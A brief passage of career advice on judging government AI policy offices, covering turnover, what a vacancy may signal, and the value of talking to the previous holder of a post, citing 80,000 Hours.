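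Low job security and high turnover are common in government AI policy jobs, so one departure is weak evidence about an office. A vacancy may be a good sign if the office has just received money to expand. 80,000 Hours recommends talking to people who have worked in or near an office, because outsiders can't easily see how much informal influence it has. The most useful person to talk to is probably the last person to hold the post, especially if they left after a dispute over a finding.
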